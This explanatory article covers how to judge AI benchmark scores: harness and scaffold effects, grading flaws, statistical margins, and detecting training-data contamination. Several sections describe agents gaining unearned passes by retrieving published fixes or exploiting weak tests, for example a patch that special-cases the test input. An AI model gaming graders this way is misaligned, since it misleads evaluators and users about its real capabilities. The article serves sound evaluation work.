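# How to tell whether an AI model's reported benchmark results can be trusted

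## What a benchmark score measures and how it can be inflated

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run a new model on several benchmarks and publish the scores with the release, usually as percentages. Buyers use these scores to compare products, researchers use them to track progress, and safety teams use some of them to judge what a model could do without supervision. A score depends on the model, but also on the software around it, the tasks and the marking method, and a fault in any of those three can raise or lower it.

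### From a task to a percentage

In older benchmarks, the tester put a question to the model, and a program compared the answer with a key. Many current benchmarks instead test agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A model only produces output, so an agent needs software, called a scaffold, to carry its commands to the tools and bring back the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent evaluation tests the model and scaffold together. The scaffold can matter a great deal. On a smaller version of one coding benchmark, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. A score therefore measures the model together with the scaffold and the effort setting (roughly, how much computation it may spend on reasoning) that the tester gave it.

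The grader decides whether an answer counts as correct. It can be a program, a second model working from written criteria, or a person. Programs are cheap and consistent but tend to reject valid answers in unexpected forms. Models handle open-ended answers better, but their verdicts vary from run to run. Human experts are slow and expensive. The harness consists of the scaffold, grader, computing environment, network access and time limits. Usage varies, however. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "harness" for something close to the scaffold alone, so it helps to check what a developer means by the word.

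Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built the coding benchmark *SWE-bench* (2023) from 2,294 real software problems in 12 popular Python projects. Each problem began as an issue, which is a public bug report or request on the code-hosting site GitHub. A programmer had already solved each one and supplied tests with the solution. A year later, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that software developers had screened for quality. OpenAI has since stopped using it, but newer coding benchmarks still follow the same design.

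OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces one of the 500 problems, which concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. According to the bug report, the function kernS, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashes on the input (2\*x)/(x-1) because the code refers to a variable before giving it a value. The harness gives the agent this report and a copy of the code from before the fix. The agent can't see the tests, but it can search the files, run the failing line, edit the function and submit its change, known as a patch.

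The harness then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the programmer's original repair is in place. For the SymPy task, the new test checks that kernS returns 2x/(x − 1) for the input in the report.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the original repair. They catch patches that break something else.

Benchmark builders can find both groups of tests automatically. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of the same kind, runs the same tests on the code without and then with the original repair, and records which results change. An attempt succeeds only if every test in both groups passes. Nobody has to read the patch, and the tests may not cover everything it affects, as *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out. The pass rate is the share of tasks that the grader accepts, so a system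 that solves 400 of the 500 tasks to the grader's satisfaction scores 80%. The harness also keeps a transcript, a step-by-step record of what the agent wrote, ran and received.

### Overfitting and its relatives

A model overfits when it adapts to peculiarities of its training examples, so that it does well on those and worse on new ones. The usual safeguard is to hold some examples back. If these had no influence on the model, its score on them is a fair estimate of how it will do on more of the same kind. A benchmark is supposed to serve as this held-back set. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a closely related problem in medicine, in which models trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognize which scans came from hospitals with more pneumonia, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

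A benchmark score can be inflated by contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The SymPy repair is in a public code repository, and many developers train models on such repositories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares this to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam. They may not remember the answers word for word, but they will do better than students who never saw them.

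Benchmark-specific optimisation, often called benchmaxxing, also happens during development but doesn't involve training on the test items. A developer might train heavily on short Python bug reports laid out like those in SWE-bench, or produce a dozen versions of a model and release whichever scores best. Some of this is ordinary engineering, since training a model to repair Python code does make it better at that task. The score misleads when it improves more than the model's ability outside the benchmark.

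Other errors arise while the test is running. In answer retrieval, the agent finds an existing solution instead of working one out. On the SymPy task, it could install a later version of the library and copy the repaired function. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that evaluates AI models, report such behaviour from the centre's own test records. Both CAISI and OpenAI extend the term "contamination" to include answer retrieval. Distinguishing retrieval from memorisation is useful because cutting off network access can stop an agent from fetching an answer, but not from using one the model has already memorised.

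Grader exploitation means getting an answer accepted through a weakness in the grading. The SymPy report quotes the same input that the hidden test uses, so a patch that recognised this one string and returned the expected expression would pass the test without fixing the underlying bug. OpenAI's reviewers gave that test their best rating, but they were asked whether it would reject valid solutions, so a test with that rating can still accept a bad one.

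Faulty benchmark tasks can make scores too high or too low, even when neither the model nor the developer has done anything unusual. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two requirements for a sound task. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that passing the grader indicates success. One task in the original SWE-bench, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, clearly lacked outcome validity. The issue reported that the library ignored a certain setting, but the hidden test required a deprecation warning with exact wording that programmers had settled on in a later discussion, which the agent could not see. An agent could therefore fix the reported fault and get no credit.

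### Whose intent counts

People often call both answer retrieval and grader exploitation reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Because the score is a proxy, such as passing tests as a proxy for working code, training also strengthens shortcuts that pass the tests.

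A model normally learns nothing during a benchmark run, so strictly there is no reward to hack. The term "reward hacking" still applies because, as in training, an automatic grader stands in for what a person wanted and can give high scores to something else. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, notes that models may have had the chance to learn such strategies in training, before they are evaluated. OpenAI's playbook defines reward hacking broadly enough to cover both settings, as a high score reached by a shortcut or behaviour outside the evaluator's intent.

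CAISI uses the term evaluation cheating, which Hamin and Edelman define as a model exploiting a gap between what the evaluator wanted a task to measure and how the task works in practice, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". A model can cheat in this sense without breaking a written rule. CAISI holds that what matters for measurement is whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, so it does not try to establish whether the model understood, or should have understood, that the evaluator would object. Either way, the result misleads readers and makes comparisons unfair, because a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions scores lower than one that does not.

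An experiment by Zhu and colleagues strongly supports CAISI's position. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible. In these tasks, a customer wants to change a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change, and the agent should recognise this. Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that returns an empty response every time. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. The empty-response agent had no intentions, but its score was still worthless as a measure of customer service.

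Other evaluators define cheating a little differently. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reserves the word for actions that are outside a task's scope or against its explicit rules, and likewise does not take it to imply deceptive intent. This suits the institute's cybersecurity tests, which come with a written scope. CAISI's definition covers more when the instructions don't mention an action, such as searching the web for a walkthrough. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) considers the model's intent only when deciding whether to label a pass a "violation". The transcript must show a concrete exploit, a knowing choice to use it (unless the act is deceptive in itself) and a bearing on the grade. If any of these is missing, a pass that does not reflect the intended ability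 still counts as unearned. This seems the right way to treat intent, because someone deciding whether to give an agent access to company systems has good reason to care whether it knowingly got around the rules, but its intent does not change how many passes to subtract from the score.

CAISI's approach has a drawback, because evaluators often do not write down their intent. A programmer fixing a bug would normally look online for a known solution, and it is not obvious that an agent should get no credit for doing the same. Hamin and Edelman therefore recommend clear rules in the task instructions and standard expectations for each benchmark about what an agent may use.

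### The arithmetic of a reported score

An unearned pass, then, is a task that counts as solved although the system did not meet the intended requirements. Graders also reject some correct work. With one attempt per task, the reported figure follows from a simple identity:

**reported passes = tasks truly solved − correct solutions rejected + unearned passes**

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a system truly solves 60 of them. Overly strict tests reject 5 of the correct solutions. The system also passes 15 of the 40 tasks it did not solve. The reported result is 60 − 5 + 15 = 70, or 70%.

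The verdict was wrong on 20 tasks, but the score is only ten points too high because the two kinds of error partly cancel. Removing only the unearned passes gives 55%, which is too low, and repairing only the strict tests gives 75%, which is further from the truth than the original score. Luo and colleagues report the share of passes that are unearned as the "integrity gap". In this example it is 15 out of 70, or about 21%.

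Errors of this size can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second system correctly solves 65 of the same tasks, but the strict tests reject 5 of those solutions and only 2 of its wrong solutions pass. Its reported score would be 62%, and a buyer would see it eight points behind the first system, which actually solves five fewer tasks.

Answer retrieval and grader exploitation add to the unearned passes, and faulty tasks can add to either kind of error. Contamination is harder to place in the sum. A pass that comes from memory is unearned if the benchmark was meant to test problem-solving, but a remembered patch looks like any other good patch, and an auditor reading the transcript may well count it among the 60. With benchmark-specific optimisation, the system does solve the benchmark's tasks. In both cases, the count of 60 can look right for these 100 tasks but poorly predict the result on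 the next 100.

### Three meanings of "trustworthy"

People who call a benchmark result trustworthy may be making any of three claims:

- The number is what the harness produced. The named system, run on the named tasks under the stated conditions, really got this score.
- The number reflects the named ability. A high coding score comes from skill at coding, and not from memory or a lenient grader.
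- The number carries over to the user's work. Evaluators call this external validity: the result holds outside the setting of the test.

A result can meet the first condition and fail the other two. For example, the τ-bench grader really did give the empty-response agent a score of 38%. SWE-bench Verified is a less extreme case. The best scores on it rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI had concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training, and no longer showed meaningful progress in real software development. Its complaint was not that anyone had misreported the scores.

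A model may do worse on other work than its benchmark score suggests, even if it earned the score by solving the problems itself. SWE-bench draws on a dozen well-known open-source projects, all in Python. Such a model may still struggle with a company's private code in another language, where bug reports are vaguer and there are few tests to run. The gap is wider for an agent that scores well by finding published fixes, because it will find none for a bug that exists only in the company's own code.

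## Establishing what was run and how precise the score is

A reported score belongs to one system, tested on one set of tasks under one set of conditions, so the first step is to identify all three. A reader needs to know the exact model version and effort setting, the scaffold and tools, the rules on network access, the time or token budget, the number of attempts per task, the benchmark version and task subset, and who ran the test. Developers do not always publish all of this. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two Stanford researchers looked up one internal benchmark in its system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. They found that OpenAI had not given the number of test items, according to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW.

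### Why each detail matters

The tested version of a model may not be the one customers can use. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal build. TNW reports that one of OpenAI's published scores for GPT-5.6 Sol came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy.

Tools can change what a test measures. In one experiment on puzzle games, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for individual games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the people who set the human baseline had no such tools. With network access, a model may also be able to look up the answers.

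A time limit can turn slow successes into failures. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gave each system 50 minutes per coding task and graded whatever patch existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 of 642 tasks but passed 65 of those 78, so a longer limit could have added at most about two percentage points. It also helps to check whether a run followed the tester's own rules. The testing policy of ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the puzzle games, caps spending at $10,000 per run, but the cheapest of its twelve Astra runs cost $17,332.

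Benchmarks with almost the same name can differ a lot. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks. Version 2 has 642, most of which differ from the originals because Dan and colleagues repaired them. They also publish results for a "Hard" subset of 51 tasks, on which Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 58.8%, compared with 94.9% on the full set.

Finally, two testers can get different results from what looks like the same test. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS, not the government's CAISI), reports 54.7% for GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold. OpenAI had reported 57.7%. CAIS had blocked GitHub and hidden each project's history so that agents could not look up fixes. The three-point gap may come from that, from chance or from some other setting. Outside testers can also get higher scores than the developer. CAIS got 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 with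 a plain command-line scaffold, while Anthropic had reported 53.4%.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying moves. The score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people, so it isn't a simple pass rate. On the day OpenAI launched Astra, ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for it on the same set of games. The two runs used different harnesses and different effort settings, "max" for the lower score and "high" for the higher one. The full results separate the effect of the harness from the effect of the effort setting.

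| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With effort held fixed, changing the harness shifts the score by 36 points at "max" and 45 points at "high". The harnesses differ mainly in how they handle the model's memory. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and, when a conversation grows too long, condenses the earlier part (compaction).

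OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem two months earlier. The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been. This probably also explains why effort makes such a difference to Astra in the first column of the table and hardly any in the second, since a model that keeps its conclusions has less to work out again.

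Only the Standard figure can be compared with those of other providers' models, because ARC Prize tested those models in the same way. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW did this in its launch coverage, but later gave 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison, which is still a very large improvement.

OpenAI makes a reasonable case against relying on the Standard harness alone. It argues that tests should use the settings its customers use, and a customer who builds on OpenAI's interface with those settings will get results closer to those in the second column. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts part of this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings open to every customer, if the tester reports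 the settings and the cost. A test with Duke University, which The Decoder also covered, supports this distinction. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both of its harnesses.

Choosing which effort setting to report can also change the score, by a smaller amount. OpenAI's draft announcement for journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6%, and the published version gave 99.99%. In ARC Prize's table, the adapter result is 98.6% at "max" and 99.9% at "high", so OpenAI may have switched to the setting with the best score. The adapter scores don't rise steadily with effort, and differences of about a point between them may be noise.

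### How much a scaffold changes a coding score

The harness does not always matter this much. Dan and colleagues ran three openly available models on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, each in three harnesses. One harness, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such time limit.

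| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

(Dan and colleagues calculated the spreads before rounding.) For GLM-5.3, the differences are no larger than chance would produce. Kimi K3's 1.7-point difference is just statistically significant by the usual test, but it is one of six comparisons for these two models, and one borderline result among six is not surprising. Inkling clearly did worse in Pi. The two stronger models scored so close to 100% that no scaffold could have raised their scores by much, so their spreads may be small partly because the tasks were easy.

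Dan and colleagues also split up the variance, a measure of how much the individual results (solved or failed) differ. The identity of the task accounts for 31.7% of it, the model for 2.65% and the scaffold for 0.29%. Another 0.36% comes from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and the remaining 65% is variation from run to run on individual tasks. The scaffold's share is small because it is a share of the variation among single results, which is much larger than the variation among averages. Averaged over the three models, the scaffolds' scores still ranged from 92.2% to 95.2%, a three-point difference that is often larger than the gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

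The choice of scaffold had a much larger effect in CAIS's tests on the original SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.4 mini scored 50.7% in Codex and 38.3% in Terminus-2, which offers only a command line. For the full GPT-5.4, the gap was about four points. The effect depends on the model and the tasks, so it has to be measured. Readers can't apply a standard correction to a score from an unfamiliar scaffold.

### The margin of error

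Even when all the conditions are known, a score is only an estimate. The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of all the similar tasks that its authors might have used, and another sample would have given a slightly different result. For a pass rate p on N tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error is

**SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)**

and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times this. At a pass rate of 80% on 731 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 731), or 1.48 percentage points, and the margin is 2.9 points either way. On a benchmark of 89 tasks the margin is 8.3 points, so a score of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 72% to 88%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

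The formula assumes the tasks are independent. SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from only 11 code repositories, and a model that struggles with one repository may fail several related tasks. If so, the real margin of error is wider than the formula gives.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Position* that the formula also fails near 0% and 100%. If a system passes 20 tasks out of 20, its standard error is zero, as though the system could never fail. The usual margin can also be too narrow at less extreme scores. In simulations with 100 tasks and true pass rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

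For small benchmarks, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising. It includes a candidate rate θ if

**|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ) / N)**

The Wilson interval's standard error depends on the true pass rate, θ, instead of the observed rate, so it does not fall to zero when a system passes every test. For 20 passes out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson intervals for pass/fail data, after comparing several methods on artificial and real test results.

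Claude Opus 5, at the top of the SWE-Bench Pro V2 table, failed only four of the 642 tasks, a score of 99.4%. The usual formula gives a range from 98.8% to just under 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 98.4% to 99.8%. The Wilson interval extends further below the score than above it, as it should for a score so close to 100%. Neither interval accounts for faulty grading, contamination or other errors that would remain even with more tasks of the same kind.

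### Variation between runs

Running the same system again on the same tasks usually gives a different score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models in two scaffolds, each at two temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word), and ran every combination ten times. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. In one scaffold, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9%, but a single run could have scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4%.

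Results still varied between runs at temperature zero, a setting that should make a model choose the same words every time. Rounding in the hardware and the way servers batch requests still produce small differences. These often appear in the first few percent of an agent's work and then lead it to take different steps.

The models in that study were fairly weak by current standards, but newer models' scores also vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of web programming, gives results from three full runs of several commercial models. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 varied by about 0.025 between runs, while the gap between the two models was 0.001. Fable 5's scores varied by much less, 0.004.

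Most of the variation seems to come from borderline tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), one system attempted the same 32 test cases five times. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Scores on a single task can vary widely. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

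The margin in the previous section already includes variation between runs, because each result depends on which tasks are in the benchmark and how the model's attempt at each one went. Repeating the test averages out only the variation between attempts. For example, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in one of the scaffolds that Bjarnason and colleagues used, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula gives a margin of 4.2 points for a single run. Averaging ten runs would reduce it to about 3.1 points, and further runs would hardly help, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from having only 500 tasks.

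Repeated runs are more useful for finding out whether a change improved a system on those same 500 tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. Many published results come from a single run. ARC Prize, for instance, has a policy of using one run rather than averaging several.

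### One attempt or several

Pass@1 is the chance that a system solves a task in one attempt. A tester can estimate it from one run or, more precisely, from the average of several. Two different measures have similar names. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

DeepSWE-preview's pass@1 was 34.4%. With five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5). A developer could truthfully publish any of the three numbers. Pass@5 is a fair guide for a user who can easily recognise a good answer, for example by running an existing full set of tests. Pass^5 matters more to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

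Simon Willison, a programmer who follows model releases, reports that OpenAI's launch figures gave Astra a score of 99.2% on SRE-Bench, a test of analysing compiled programs, "within four attempts". If this counts a task as solved when any of four independent attempts succeeds, the single-attempt rate could be anywhere from about 70% to nearly 99%. At 70%, each attempt fails 30% of the time, so all four fail in 0.8% of cases. The published score therefore isn't comparable with another model's single-attempt score (pass@1).

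Reporting the best of several complete runs credits the system with good luck that a user cannot expect to repeat. For Qwen3-32B in the example above, the best of ten runs was 2.5 points above the average. Choosing the best of several model versions can inflate a score similarly.

### When two published scores can be compared

Two scores are comparable only if the testers used the same benchmark version, task subset and grader, the same rules on tools and network access, similar budgets, and the same way of counting attempts. If any of these conditions is unmet or unknown, the difference between the scores has no clear meaning. If only the scaffold or effort setting differs, the comparison can still help a buyer, but it is between two systems and does not show which model is better.

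The difference must also be larger than its own margin of error, which is 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²) for two separate scores. For two systems near 80%, the margin is 4.1 points on 731 tasks and 11.8 points on 89. This standard is cautious when both systems attempted the same tasks, because a paired comparison of their task-by-task results can often detect smaller differences. Still, many leaderboard rankings rest on differences too small to meet it. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 are two tasks apart out of 642, and Dan and colleagues themselves say that small differences among the strongest systems on that benchmark are not differences in capability.

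In July 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, by 38.3% to 30.2%, but this comparison does not meet the first condition. Sol's score came from the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5's came from the official test, which uses a separate, semi-private set of games and the standard harness. A reader can't convert one kind of score into the other either. ARC Prize considers the public games harder and expects lower scores on them, but with the standard harness Sol scored higher on the public games (13.3%) than in the official test (7.8%). The only matched scores for the two models are from the official test, where Opus 5 led by 30.2% to 7.8%. If the standard harness put Sol at a disadvantage, running both models on the same games, each with its own provider's settings, would correct for that.

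## Testing whether the model has memorised the test

A comparison of two models can be unfair even when they attempt the same tasks under identical conditions, because one may have seen the answers in training. A tester can't detect this contamination from the score alone and has to look for it in the training data or in the text the model produces.

### How test items get into training data

Developers train a language model in two broad stages, and test items can enter the training data at either one. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, the developer uses worked examples and reinforcement learning to train the base model to follow instructions and complete tasks.

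The simplest way for a test to get into a model's training data is through a copy on the web. Most benchmarks are public files, and people paste them into code repositories, papers and tutorials. Some, such as SWE-bench, consist of public code and bug reports that developers want for training anyway. The training data for Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base includes code changes, issues, reviews and verified fixes, according to IT之家's *百度文心开源发布 ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base 高效基座模型，总参数 280B*, a Chinese news report. A developer could therefore delete every copy of the SWE-bench file and still train on the original fixes.

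Test items also enter training data in altered form, as paraphrases, translations or forum threads about the answer. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, cite experiments in which further training on rephrased test items, or on programming questions converted to another file format, significantly affected scores. They also note that people now share a lot of model output online, some of which will contain benchmark questions.

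Synthetic data is harder to trace. Developers often have one model write training examples for another. If the first model has memorised a benchmark, its examples may include near-copies of the questions, even if the second model's developer has never opened the benchmark. Post-training collections carry a similar risk because developers assemble them from many sources of exam questions and coding tasks. These collections are much smaller than a web crawl, so a stray test item probably has more influence.

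### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items. The usual method looks for n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) that a test item shares with the training data. Normally only the developer can do this, because few developers publish their data.

Developers have also disagreed about how much overlap counts as contamination. For GPT-3, OpenAI treated an item as contaminated if it shared a run of 8 to 13 tokens with the training data. For GPT-4, it looked for three random 50-character strings from each item in the training data. For PaLM, an earlier language model, Google required more than 70% of an item's n-grams to match. Two developers can therefore report very different contamination rates for the same data.

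Singh and colleagues compared four measures, each of which gives an item a score from 0 to 1. Suppose a question is 50 tokens long, and three separate parts of it, of 12, 10 and 8 tokens, also appear in the training data. With n set to 8, the measures work as follows:

- Token-match takes the share of tokens that lie in any matching run, which is 30/50, or 0.60.
- Ngram-match takes the share of the question's 8-grams that match. There are 43 of them, and the three runs contain 5, 3 and 1, so the score is 9/43, or 0.21.
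- Token-extend resembles token-match but tolerates a few mismatched tokens, so that one changed number doesn't break a run.
- Longest-match counts only the longest run, with the same tolerance. The score here is 12/50, or 0.24.

The tester then picks a threshold and treats every item that scores above it as contaminated. Singh and colleagues check whether a measure finds items that helped the model by calculating an estimated performance gain, which is the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the items that look clean. If a model scores 70% on all 1,000 questions and 62% on the 600 that look clean, the gain is 8 points. Singh and colleagues call the whole procedure ConTAM.

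Singh and colleagues compared ways of measuring contamination on 13 benchmarks, using seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families, whose training data they could search. Longest-match, which counts only the longest run of text that a test item shares with the training data, worked best overall. This is probably because several short runs from unrelated web pages are often stock phrases, while one long run is more likely to come from the test item itself. Methods missed real contamination when they required runs of more than eight tokens or ignored text that appeared only once in the training data. Larger models gained more from contamination where they still had room to improve. Singh and colleagues conclude that many developers have underestimated the effect of contamination in their published analyses.

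The method has two weaknesses. The gain doesn't prove memorisation, because questions that overlap with the web may be easier for some other reason, such as being about well-known facts. An n-gram search also misses paraphrases and translations, so some of the "clean" items will be contaminated, which makes the gain look smaller than it is.

### Testing without the training data

Outsiders have to judge from a model's behaviour whether it has memorised a test. Some benchmark authors make this easier by putting a canary string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file. Developers can search for the string to find the files and leave them out of training. To check whether they did, a tester can give the model the start of the string and ask for the rest. If the model completes it correctly, it has seen the string before, because the rest is far too long to guess. This check needs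 only ordinary access to the model. It fails when someone has copied the questions without the string, or when a developer has removed the string and kept the questions. A model may also have learned the string from a page that quoted it without any test items.

Likelihood tests need more access, because they use the probability that the model assigns to each token. A model tends to assign higher probabilities to text from its training data than to new text. However, high probabilities are weak evidence of memorisation, because a simply worded question is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it. Better tests compare different versions of the same item. *Training on the benchmark is not all you need* shuffles the answer options of multiple-choice questions, which leaves the meaning unchanged, and checks whether the model assigns one order a much higher probability than the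 others.

The four options in a multiple-choice question can be arranged in 24 ways. If a model has never seen the questions and has no other reason to prefer an order, it should assign the highest probability to the published order about once in 24 times, or for about 21 questions out of 500. If it does so for 200, it has very likely seen the questions. The tester has to allow for natural orders, such as numbers from smallest to largest, which any model may prefer. Many commercial services don't return the probabilities the test requires.

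CoDeC (contamination detection via context), which Zawalski and colleagues proposed in 2025, also works from probabilities. The tester measures how confidently the model predicts an item, then puts a few other items from the same benchmark in front of it and measures again. The extra examples usually help with unfamiliar material, because they show the model the format and subject. If the model has memorised the benchmark, they add little and may disrupt its recall, so its confidence often falls. The score is the share of items for which confidence falls. If it falls for 80 items out of 100, the benchmark or something very like it was probably in the training data. CoDeC scores the benchmark as a whole, so it can't identify which items leaked. It may also fail to distinguish a model that memorised the test from one that trained on thousands of similar questions.

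In a completion test, the tester gives the model part of an item and asks for the rest. A model can sometimes guess the rest from half a question, so the strongest versions supply almost nothing. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly because frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and *Seed-Regression*, a test of code reasoning, quotes one of OpenAI's examples. Given only a task's ID, django\_\_django-11099, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the problem description and the programmer's fix. The ID names the project but doesn't describe the bug, so the task must have been in the model's training data. This one example doesn't show how many of the benchmark's 500 tasks the model has memorised, or how much that raises its score.

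In 2024, Singh and colleagues were pessimistic about all methods that don't search the training data, and cited research that had found them inaccurate. Their pessimism is fair for tests that rely on small differences in probability, but less so when a model writes out a long passage that it could not have guessed.

### Base models that recite the test

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for such passages in four public base models, across 20 benchmarks. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, as is normal when testing a base model. They turned off the settings that normally stop the model after its answer, and compared what it wrote next with the other items in the test set.

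Qin and colleagues count a match only if the model writes out the complete question, all the answer options or the accompanying passage, and the reference answer together in one item. Only capitalisation and spacing may differ, so a paraphrase doesn't count, and neither does a working program that differs from the benchmark's own solution. They also exclude the current question and the solved examples, so text the model copies from its prompt doesn't count.

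When Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base received problem 66 from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, it answered and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, with the reference solutions. It also reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from the original file. After a question from OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, it produced 15 more items, 14 of which matched the test set completely.

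ERNIE recited 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of OpenBookQA, 80.1% of GSM8K (school arithmetic) and 34.6% of GPQA (graduate-level science). Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base recited 73.8% of HumanEval but at most a few percent of the other three. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base recited 9.1% and 6.7% of HumanEval, and nothing from OpenBookQA or GPQA.

This is strong evidence that the test items were in the training data. Because ERNIE reproduced them in the order of the original file, it was probably trained on copies of whole test sets, not just scattered discussions of them. The matching order isn't evidence that anyone put them there on purpose. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes the released model as a snapshot from the end of pre-training, so the leak must have happened in pre-training.

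To estimate how much the leaks raised the scores, Qin and colleagues recalculated each score with every recited item marked wrong. They call the result the Anti-Hack score. The table shows the averages over all 20 benchmarks under the strict rule and two looser ones.

| Base model | Reported average | Question, options and answer recited | Question and options recited | Question recited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
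| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 62.94 | 60.93 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 71.87 | 71.06 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 77.20 | 76.41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 74.97 | 74.45 |

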